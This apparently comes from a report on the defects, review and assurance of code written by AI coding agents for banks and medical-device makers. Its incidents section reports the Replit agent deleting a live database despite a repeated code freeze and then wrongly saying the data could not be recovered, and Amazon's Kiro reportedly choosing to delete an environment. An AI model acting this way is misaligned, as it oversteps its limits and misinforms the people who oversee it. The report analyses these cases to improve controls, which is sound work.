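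In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 29%, and the number of commits did not change significantly. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

A further analysis suggests that most of the additional warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. The added complexity matters to a regulated firm because its reviewers have to understand the code before they approve it.

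Static analysis warnings are also a rough measure of defects, since many concern maintainability or are false alarms. A configuration file shows only that someone in the project tried Cursor. The effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects with signs of heavier use, as one would expect if Cursor caused them. Developers in the comparison projects may have used ChatGPT or Copilot, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to the usual tools of the time.

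### Defects per change and defects in total

Whether agents make software better or worse can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a bank's payments team releases 100 changes a month, six of which contain a defect. With agents, it releases 300 changes a month, each twice as long, and 12 contain a defect. The number of defective changes has doubled per month, but it has fallen by a third per change released and by two-thirds per line of code changed.

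| | Before | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 100 | 300 |
| Lines per change | 50 | 100 |
| Defects per 100 changes | 6 | 4 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Defects a month | 6 | 12 |

The total doubles because $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. If output grows by a factor of $k$, defects per change have to fall to $1/k$ of their old level to keep the total steady, so this team's defects per change would have had to fall by two thirds.

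An agent's vendor could truthfully say that the team's code now has a third as many defects per line. The number of defects per change, which helps a reviewer judge how suspicious to be of the next change, also fell. However, the total number of defects, which is what affects the bank's customers, rose. The bank may still think the additional features are worth the additional defects, but more features don't make an infusion pump safer if it has twice as many dangerous defects.

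The tripling is hypothetical, and the average increase in He and colleagues' study was far smaller. But most studies of project records report a rate per change or per line, and a firm can't calculate its total from that rate without knowing how much its output will grow.

### Follow-up fixes, reverts and surviving code

One way to measure defects is to see whether a change soon needs fixing. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from AIDev and looked for later pull requests, classed as fixes, that edited the same files within 30 days. They then used a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Of the positive judgments that a researcher rechecked, 90% were correct.

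Over the same period in 2025, 3.68% of the agents' pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of those by people. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small. The method also misses any defect that took longer than a month to fix, and those may be the defects that matter most in safety-related software.

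*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), another study of AIDev, found no such disadvantage. It compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests in Python projects with the same number by people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or somewhat less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

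Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests to see whether and when someone changed or deleted them. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of people's had been changed or deleted. These figures give every pull request equal weight. If every line counts equally, a few enormous pull requests dominate the results, and the difference within projects is no longer significant.

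A line of code may last because it is correct, or because nobody has found its defects or dares to change it. Rahman and colleagues checked for this by classifying the commits that changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed people's lines, so there was little sign that agents' code contained more hidden defects. But the researchers could only count defects that someone had found by the end of the year.

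Khosravani and Mockus counted how often projects reverted, or undid, changes. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's, but they reverted commits by the agent OpenHands more often than people's (1.38% against 1.03%). *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that a project may also revert a change because of a redesign, even if the change has no defect.

For bug fixes made by people, Khosravani and Mockus also checked who had last changed the same file. Claude Code had done so only a third as often as its share of commits would predict, which they treat as evidence against the idea that AI introduces more defects. But the measure has a serious gap because it leaves out fixes made by agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent. If Claude Code behaves similarly, the count would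 miss many of the defects it introduces.

The largest study of code quality, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), has no comparison with human-written code. It used static analysis to check the code before and after each of 302,579 commits with an AI label. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89% affected only how easy the code is to maintain. In the latest version of the code, 22.7% of the issues that could be tracked were still present. The AI tools removed slightly more maintainability issues than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

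In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent Devin wrote a function that used an undefined variable, so the function crashed whenever it ran. The bug remained for 42 days before someone fixed it. The structural coverage that DO-178C requires from level C upwards would have exposed the bug before release, because any test that ran that line would have failed.

### Why the results differ

Agents may get easier work than human developers do. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which examined the top 1,000 projects on GitHub, found AI-generated code concentrated in tests, documentation and code that connects other parts of a program, while people still wrote most of the core logic. A low defect rate on such tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent would write a pump's dose calculation.

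Researchers can correct for this only roughly. When Rahman and colleagues compared pull requests of the same type in the same project, the lines agents wrote still lasted longer. But the type "fix" covers correcting both a misspelt label and a wrong dose. The mix of tasks also differs between pull requests and direct commits. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits.

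Developers who adopt coding agents may also differ from those who don't, in skill or in the pressure they are under. Comparing changes within one project removes the differences between projects, but not the differences between developers on that project.

Adopting an agent can also change how much effort developers put into finding defects. Bug fixes made up a larger share of commits in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. The agent may have introduced more bugs, or the developers may have used it to clear a backlog of old ones. A device maker that starts using agents both to write code and to search for defects would see its defect count rise even if the code were no worse. Sorting defects by when they entered the code, instead of when they were found, would help separate the two effects.

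A project's decision to merge or reject a change is an even weaker measure. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests and concluded that these outcomes reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working. For example, a maintainer may close a correct change because someone else has already solved the problem.

### Published vulnerabilities

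A disclosed vulnerability in widely used software normally gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for entries where AI-generated code introduced the flaw. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, rating 43 of them high or critical.

InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the number of new cases rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Developers may have been producing more AI-generated code or labelling it more often, so the rise doesn't show that the code was getting less secure.

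The 78 cases also can't be used to estimate AI's share of all vulnerabilities. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to tell who wrote the faulty lines. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, which seems to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 security advisories. Most traces of AI authorship are gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao thinks the true total may be five to ten times what the radar detects.

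One of the recent cases is in wolfSSL's encryption code for small microcontrollers, a kind of chip found in many cars and medical devices. The radar traces the flaw to Devin. A device maker that bans coding agents could still ship agent-written code in a library like this one, and its main protection would be the controls on software of unknown provenance (SOUP).

*SWE-chat* (2026) ran a static analyser on commits from real users of coding agents. Commits it classes as vibe-coded introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when a person and an agent wrote the code together and 0.12 when a person wrote it alone. This fits the idea that human involvement makes agents' code safer, but people may also choose vibe coding for prototypes whose security they don't much care about.

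### Figures from vendors

CodeRabbit reported in December 2025 that AI-generated code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code, a figure that *VibeGuard* (2026) repeats. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if customers think generated code is risky. The independent studies of AIDev examine the same question with published methods and have more mixed results.

GitClear, which sells software for analysing developers' work, reported that as AI assistants spread, developers were revising or reverting more code within two weeks of writing it. Rahman and colleagues tested whether this holds for agents. Within 14 days, someone had changed 9.6% of the lines written by people, 12.0% of Devin's, and 8.3% of those from the other four agents, mainly Copilot and Codex. Agents' code was therefore not generally shorter-lived than people's.

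### Can reviewers keep up?

If the bank team's reviewers can read 200 changes a month and the team now produces 300, the backlog grows by 100 a month and reaches 600 after six months. The reviewers would probably start to skim long before then. Public records show how large the changes were, how long they waited and whether anyone commented, but not how long reviewers spent reading.

Some agents make larger changes than people do, but not all. Khosravani and Mockus found that the median OpenHands commit added 52 lines, compared with 28 for people's commits in the same projects, but they sampled only 99 commits. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, pull requests from Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than people's, and those from Copilot changed fewer.

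*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. A quick merge could mean that the change was simple or that nobody looked at it closely.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without any human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for people's pull requests. However, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no reviewer other than the author.

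Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether this developer counts as independent. Researchers can defend either choice, but a bank would be unwise to count the developer as independent, for the reasons given in the payment-limit example. If the developer doesn't count, agents' code gets less independent review than people's. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) suggests that projects require approval from a third party so that an agent can't both write and merge a change.

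These records make it hard to tell how much review helps. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all projects, the agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a project, however, those with more review comments were more likely to need a fix, probably because difficult changes get more comments and contain more defects. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits. Among pull requests that touched a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A firm could assign a second reviewer when a pull request has been reworked repeatedly.

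Agarwal and colleagues turned to opinions because their own measurements were sensitive to such choices. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and used language models to label the main claims in a sample of 3,100. From these labels, they built a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Its central claim is that an agent's effect on software depends on how a team organises review and how much expertise its reviewers have.

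The people quoted disagree about whether code review has become the bottleneck, whether humans still need to do it, and whether developers are losing their understanding of the code. Their posts suggest hypotheses to test, but they don't show how common these problems are. People with strong views and companies with something to sell post more than others, and some of the posts may themselves be AI-generated.

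Opinions on what to do are just as divided. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* found 44 documents that take a position. Twelve propose restricting who may submit pull requests, eleven propose replacing them with another unit of work, and only one proposes abolishing both pull requests and human review. GitHub already lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders, which protects volunteer maintainers but would do little for a bank whose own developers create the backlog.

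### From open source to regulated teams

Half of the projects in He and colleagues' study had three contributors or fewer, so many would have struggled to arrange an independent review. He and colleagues expect that mandatory reviews and dedicated testers in companies might catch problems before they accumulate. Most of these studies cover mainly Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, whereas the code in brakes and flight controls is usually in C or a similar language. AIDev's pull requests date from before August 2025, so they come from much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

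For these reasons, a firm shouldn't take 3.68%, or any other rate in these studies, as a forecast for its own code. It also can't assume its rate would be lower. Its checks should remove more defects than a volunteer project's, but its software may be older and more complicated, and its agents may have been trained on little similar code.

Each defect probably has more serious consequences in a regulated product. In the open-source projects, about half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. But a device maker that finds a defect after release has to analyse how the correction affects the whole system, test the system again and perhaps recall the device. An agent that quickly repairs its own faulty changes may be acceptable for a web application, but faulty pump software may reach a patient before the agent repairs it.

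## Case reports and incidents

Project records show how often someone had to repair a change, but seldom why the checks missed the defect. Case reports and incident accounts can sometimes explain why, but few come from regulated firms, and much of the detail comes from people describing their own work or defending their own product.

### A healthcare platform built by agents

Ferris and Bonilla studied a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. It also runs things its users never see, such as access control, backups and audits. Coding agents built it for an operator who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

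For each new feature, she described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent then wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the change. The change then went to a private test site, where she tried it. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which saw the others' answers. She could also use new agents to audit larger parts of the system.

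She had to approve everything before it went live, and file permissions and the system's design kept production data out of the agents' reach. She also decided which lessons from one session became standing rules for later ones, which mattered because a mistaken rule could affect everything the agents wrote afterwards.

A bank could not copy this arrangement unchanged, because the same person instructed the agents and approved the release. Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform complied with any rules, including HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

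The operator was more sceptical of her tests than many developers are. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had failures recreated to confirm that the matching tests would fail, which is the idea behind mutation testing.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with 84 items from three public lists of security weaknesses and the HIPAA security provisions. The checks covered 69 items (82%) and missed the other 15, although nobody had consulted these references while building the checks. This is a good result for someone without training, but the models may well have learned the lists during training. An item counted as covered if a check addressed it, which does not establish that the platform was secure.

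### How the platform's checks failed

Several monitors were supposed to make sure that the platform had backups, but they confirmed that intermediate events had taken place, not that a usable backup existed. Such a monitor might report success when a backup job finished, even if the job had saved an empty file. A better check would restore the backup on a spare machine and compare the records with the originals.

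One audit stopped running, and nobody received a failure message. An audit that isn't running can't send an alert, so a separate program has to check that its result arrives by a set time and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

Another report's pass rate counted only the checks that had returned a result. If 90 of 100 checks pass and 10 fail, the rate is 90%. If the ten failing checks then crash before they report anything, the rate rises to 90 out of 90, or 100%, even though the system is in a worse state than before. Dividing by the number of checks that should have run would prevent this.

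The most serious failure came from a monitor that could act on its own findings. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. Unlike the other faulty checks, which could hide a problem, this one created a problem. If the monitor had only been able to alert a person, the same error would have wasted a few minutes of that person's time.

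All of these failures involved things the operator could not see for herself. She could open a page on the test site and notice that it was wrong, but for backups and audits she depended on reports from other software. An experienced engineer might have asked for a trial restore at the start, but human engineers also write monitors that check the wrong thing, and this case can't show whether agents do so more often. Agents make it easy to add checks, and a long list of passed checks can be more reassuring than it should be.

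That is a particular problem for regulated firms, because an assessor mostly sees results of this kind. An assessor could ask when each check last failed and who noticed. If a check has never failed, someone should deliberately break what it covers and see whether it fails.

### Zafin's banking software

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes a more conventional team at Zafin, a financial technology company. The team used AIOS, Zafin's platform for managing agents, to handle 49 feature requests in two live products. One calculates prices for banks with hundreds of millions of accounts, and the other helps bankers negotiate deals with clients. All six authors work for Zafin, so the company was studying its own product.

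AIOS fixes the order of the steps and lets the agent choose how to carry out each one, as long as it produces the evidence that step requires. Every agent has its own identity in the staff directory and only the permissions it needs, and a proxy limits what it can reach over the network. If a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask a question, and work stops until someone answers. The platform keeps the prompts, outputs, plans and test results. After a successful job, the agent writes a case study, which later agents can use once an operator has reviewed it.

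Zafin asked its developers how much of the total effort, from design to production, AIOS had saved, and team leaders then checked the estimates. The average saving was 38% for the pricing product, 76% for the negotiation product and 53% overall. People had to steer or correct the work 2.9 times per request on average.

Nobody did the same work without AIOS for comparison, and METR's first trial showed that developers can believe AI has sped them up when it has slowed them down. The averages also count every request equally. If AIOS saves 80% of a 10-hour request and 20% of a 100-hour one, the average saving is 50%, but the team saves 28 of 110 hours, or about 25%.

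For assurance, the more serious gap is that Daya and colleagues did not measure code quality. They report that all the controls stayed in place, which is useful to know because a firm could easily gain speed by dropping them. But they do not report how many changes the human reviewers rejected, what defects the reviewers found, or how many defects turned up after release. Human review was "available" at three stages, but the paper does not state how many requests went through each. The case therefore shows that a financial software company can run agents inside a controlled process and keep extensive records, but not that the process catches defects.

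### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the agent on Replit, a platform for creating and running software. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which, according to SaaStr, held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, and had repeated the instruction many times, eleven of them in capital letters.

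The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it himself (Fortune, 2025). The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, nevertheless refers to permanent data loss. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database should check the entries against later reports.

The agent was able to run a destructive command because the draft app and the live app shared one database. There was no approval step, since the code freeze existed only as text in the conversation and Replit had no way to enforce it. None of this required a defect in the app's code. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but that is a generated explanation and weak evidence of what went wrong.

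Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's documentation, an app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database while the agent is working and to the production database once the app is published. If the agent runs the same deletion command now, it should destroy only test data.

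This is a better remedy than another warning because it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. However, it does not protect live data from defective code. If the agent writes a function that deletes the wrong customer records and someone publishes it, the function will run on the production database. Replit also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything, though SaaStr doubts that this amounts to a real code freeze.

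### The outages at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, had an outage in one of the company's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved. TechTarget reported that an anonymous source had told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, a senior employee also described at least two outages that occurred after engineers let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

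Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and denied that a second outage had occurred at its cloud business. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that one engineer could previously let the agent act on a live service without a colleague's agreement.

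Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but excessive permissions do no harm until someone or something uses them. An engineer with a small fault to fix would probably hesitate to delete the whole environment, whereas an agent might choose to do so in seconds. A firm that brings in agents should therefore recheck permissions that seemed safe when only people had them. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not say whether Kiro made the decision the source described.

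The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting the document was written for.

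Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denies introducing new approval rules for AI-assisted work. The Financial Times had reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval.

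Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the incident records. The two accounts are closer than they look, because a change can be "AI-assisted" without containing any generated code. If an engineer asks an agent which setting to change and then changes it by hand, the audit trail will show only the engineer. A firm that investigates only the code its agents wrote would miss this kind of error.

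| Incident | Defect in generated code | Excessive permissions | Missing approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | None reported | Yes, the agent could alter the live database | Yes, the code freeze was only an instruction |
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | None reported | Yes, by Amazon's own account | Probably, since Amazon added peer review afterwards |
| Amazon shopping site, March 2026 | Denied by Amazon | Unclear, though Amazon says one error spread too far | Disputed |

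None of the three is a confirmed case of defective generated code that passed review. Structural coverage and static analysis would not have prevented the loss of Lemkin's database. A firm that focuses only on checking generated code could still suffer the same kind of loss if its agents can reach live systems.

In QA Financial's *Deep Dive* on software testing in banks, a contributor named Colwell describes an incident in which generated code introduced a business rule that nobody had asked for. Tracing the code back to its requirements could have exposed the rule. The article does not name the firm, so readers cannot check the account.

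### Official attributions

No bank or financial supervisor appears to have publicly attributed an incident to generated code. The closest candidates are the outages of November 2026. Within about a week, Microsoft's email failed, the FAA halted flights across the United States, a classified National Security Agency network went down, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their money.

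*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and banking outages to badly implemented patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. That report relied on three unnamed sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*), while most of the organisations involved blamed system upgrades that went wrong.

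JPMorgan's spokesman blamed the bank's online banking delays on "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), from the fact-checking site Crosscheck, says official explanations from JPMorgan, the FAA and the NSA contradict the claim that AI patches caused the outages. JPMorgan's explanation does not clearly contradict it, because a faulty patch is also a software bug.

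Even if the patch story is right, it covers only how the vulnerabilities were found, not who wrote the fixes. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, so people were doing at least some of the work. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. If so, this is the review backlog from the payments team example on a much larger scale, and agents that write patches faster would make it worse unless testing also sped up.

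Community Bank, a small bank in Pennsylvania, disclosed that in May 2026 it had detected a cybersecurity incident involving an insider's unauthorised use of AI, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that generated code was involved.

The lack of official reports attributing incidents to generated code is weak evidence that such code is safe. JPMorgan's statement is typical in that it identifies the fault but not who or what wrote the code. The bank may not know, because merging code into a project often removes the labels that mark it as an agent's work. A medical device or car recall that listed "software error" as its cause would also leave the origin of the code unclear.

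Many incidents also never become public. A US securities rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to WSGR Data Advisor. But a defect in an approved change may not count as a cybersecurity incident. In *Amazon's vibe coding went awry. There are lessons for bankers*, the consultant Bradley Leimer told American Banker that an outage like Amazon's would have been a regulatory event at a bank. However, supervisors keep much of what they learn about individual banks confidential.

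Some firms may not notice the failure themselves. An expert quoted in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* warns of a "quiet disaster" in which a system makes slightly wrong decisions for months because nobody is monitoring it. The article is about AI models that make decisions, not generated code, but a generated interest calculation that rounds the wrong way could go unnoticed for just as long.

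### Why incidents don't give a rate

The number of known incidents depends on how many changes agents make, how often a change causes an incident, and how often an incident becomes public. Press reports give none of these figures. People also delete databases, so a fair comparison would need the same figures for them.

*9 seconds*, by the former financial regulator mhsu2112, proposes that the industry investigate agents' accidents as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, with technically strong, independent investigators who try to understand the accident instead of assigning blame. The dispute over Kiro shows why this would help. Amazon and the newspaper's sources argued about whether the incident was user error or AI error, when it would have been more useful to ask what the agent did, what it was allowed to do and who could have stopped it. To calculate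 an accident rate, investigators would also need firms to report how many changes their agents release and how often agents work with access to live systems, much as airlines report flights.

A firm can learn from these cases without knowing how often such incidents happen. It can replace a backup with an empty file, stop an audit, or tell an agent in a test environment to delete the database, and then see which of its controls respond.

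## Proposed ways to assure generated code, and how far they have been tested

A control can work well on ordinary faults and still miss one kind every time. This is a particular risk when the same kind of model writes the code, the tests and the review. Researchers have proposed several remedies but tested most of them only on small programs.

### The effect of a shared misunderstanding

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 contain a defect. If its reviewer misses 20% of defects, 10 escape. But if half of the 50 come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, such as the wrong meaning of "business day", the reviewer might miss all 25. If the reviewer also misses 20% of the other 25, which is five, a total of 30 defects escape.

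In general, if there are $D$ defects, the reviewer shares the cause of a proportion $s$ and misses a proportion $m$ of the rest, the number that escape is

$$E = D\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,].$$

The bank might add a second reviewer who also misses 20% of the ordinary defects, independently of the first.

| Defects that escape | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No shared misunderstanding | 10 | 2 |
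| Both reviewers share the misunderstanding behind half the defects | 30 | 26 |

The second reviewer removes four fifths of the escaped defects in the first case and hardly any in the second, where at least 25 defects will escape however many reviewers of this kind the bank adds. The bank might not notice if it tests its reviewers with ordinary planted defects, such as a plus changed to a minus, because it will measure a miss rate of 20%.

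Nobody appears to have measured $s$ for regulated software, but it is unlikely to be zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

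The closest test with coding agents repeats a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to agents and ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

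Many of the agents had made the same mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly output that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 10.

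Ron and colleagues also ran three programs at once and took the majority answer, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But if two of the three share a mistake, they outvote the correct one, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among programs from a single model achieved less than 30%.

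### Independent checking by tools, models or people

Fixed tools, such as compilers, static analysers and prewritten tests, apply the same rules however plausible the code looks. They catch only what those rules cover, and if the same rules also guide the agent, as with AUMOVIO's *verify* tool, a wrong rule will affect both the agent and the check.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) compares fixed tests with AI reviewers on small functions, each with one planted bug. In one experiment, four AI reviewers each checked five functions five times without a specification. None ever reported that one function broke a medical coding rule that bars certain injury-cause codes from being the main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Three of the four reviewers missed this every time, and all five of Claude's reviews stated that the swapped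 values were the official rule.

The fixed tests caught every bug, but Zietsman had chosen obscure rules and wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were. The experiment therefore shows that AI review can fail repeatedly and with great confidence, but not how often it fails. A bank's internal policies may be even harder for AI reviewers, since they aren't in any model's training data and a reviewer can apply them only if someone supplies them.

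Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a stricter arrangement for using a separate model:

1. The checking agent receives the specification and a description of the program's inputs and outputs, but not the code. It writes tests, which nobody may then change.
2. It reads the code and adds further tests aimed at weak points.
3. If a test fails, it tells the agent that wrote the code only which input produced which wrong result. The author never sees the tests, so it can't tailor the code to them.
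4. A person decides on the release, using a report that also lists what remains unchecked.

Sion and April tested part of this on three small services with 46 planted faults, after publishing their analysis plan. A checking agent in a fresh session caught more faults than the tests written by the coding agent. Switching the checking agent to another provider's model did not increase the number caught. The checking agent occasionally got the expected result wrong, so it would have rejected correct code.

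The original programs in this study were correct, and only the tests were too weak. The study therefore supports using a fresh session to write better tests, but it doesn't cover cases where the code's author has misunderstood the specification. The researchers also did not test the final report or a person's decision based on it.

Song found some benefit from review by a second model in a study of 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the second model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. On the ten pieces of code, the original model in a fresh session had the best balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms. A firm that can add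 only one check should probably start with a fresh session and the specification, then add a second provider if its own trials show a benefit.

People can ask what a requirement means and take responsibility for the answer. They are also slow and miss things, as the experiments with planted defects showed. The 1986 experiment found that different programmers made some of the same mistakes. The main weakness of all independent checking is that it doesn't establish what the code should do. If the specification leaves out the rule for business days, a tool, a second model and an engineer may all pass the same wrong code.

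### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect faults in the code. A tool makes small changes to the code, each producing a faulty version called a *mutant*, and runs the tests on every mutant. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that the tests *kill* a mutant if their results differ from those for the original code, and that otherwise the mutant *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

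The infusion pump has a rule that rejects any rate above 600 millilitres per hour. Suppose an agent tests it at 500 and 700, and both tests pass. The tests exercise every outcome of the rule, so structural coverage is complete.

| Mutant | Tests at 500 and 700 | With tests at 600 and 601 added |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is missing | Killed | Killed |
| The rule rejects 600 as well | Survives | Killed |
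| The limit is 650 | Survives | Killed |

The first pair of tests scores one out of three, so the engineer learns that the tests are weak and roughly where. Some mutants can never be killed. If the pump accepts only whole numbers, for example, "above 600" and "601 or more" mean the same thing. Someone has to recognise such *equivalent mutants* or waste time trying to write a test for them.

Meta uses the method on a large scale. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plants faults that could harm users' privacy and then writes tests to catch them. From 10,795 classes (units of code) in Android apps, it produced 9,095 mutants (versions of the code with a planted fault) and 571 tests. Engineers who reviewed tests from the system accepted 73% of them and judged 36% relevant to privacy.

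*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) explains that the system keeps a test only if it catches a planted fault that no existing test catches, so an equivalent mutant can't lead to a useless test. The acceptance rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many real defects the tests later prevented.

Mutation testing can give a perfect score to tests that confirm the wrong behaviour. If the agent has misread the pump's limit, as in the earlier example, its tests at 599, 600 and 601 will kill every mutant that moves the limit, but the pump will still wrongly refuse a rate of 600.

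Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) support this objection in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They had 11 models write 101,123 tests for Java code with known bugs, with each model working once from the faulty version and once from the corrected one. When the tests were written from correct code, mutation scores helped predict which models' tests would catch real bugs. They concluded that mutation testing doesn't apply to tests written from faulty code, because it requires all tests to pass at the start. Anyone using it would first have to discard the tests that had found the bug.

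The method is therefore better at protecting correct code against later changes than at checking whether new code is correct. That protection is still valuable, since most of the software defects behind the FDA's old recall figures came from changes made after release. The method also takes a lot of computing time. If the tests take five minutes, running them on 1,000 mutants takes about 83 hours on one machine, although a firm can spread the work over many machines or mutate only the lines that changed.

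### Formal proof and FORGE
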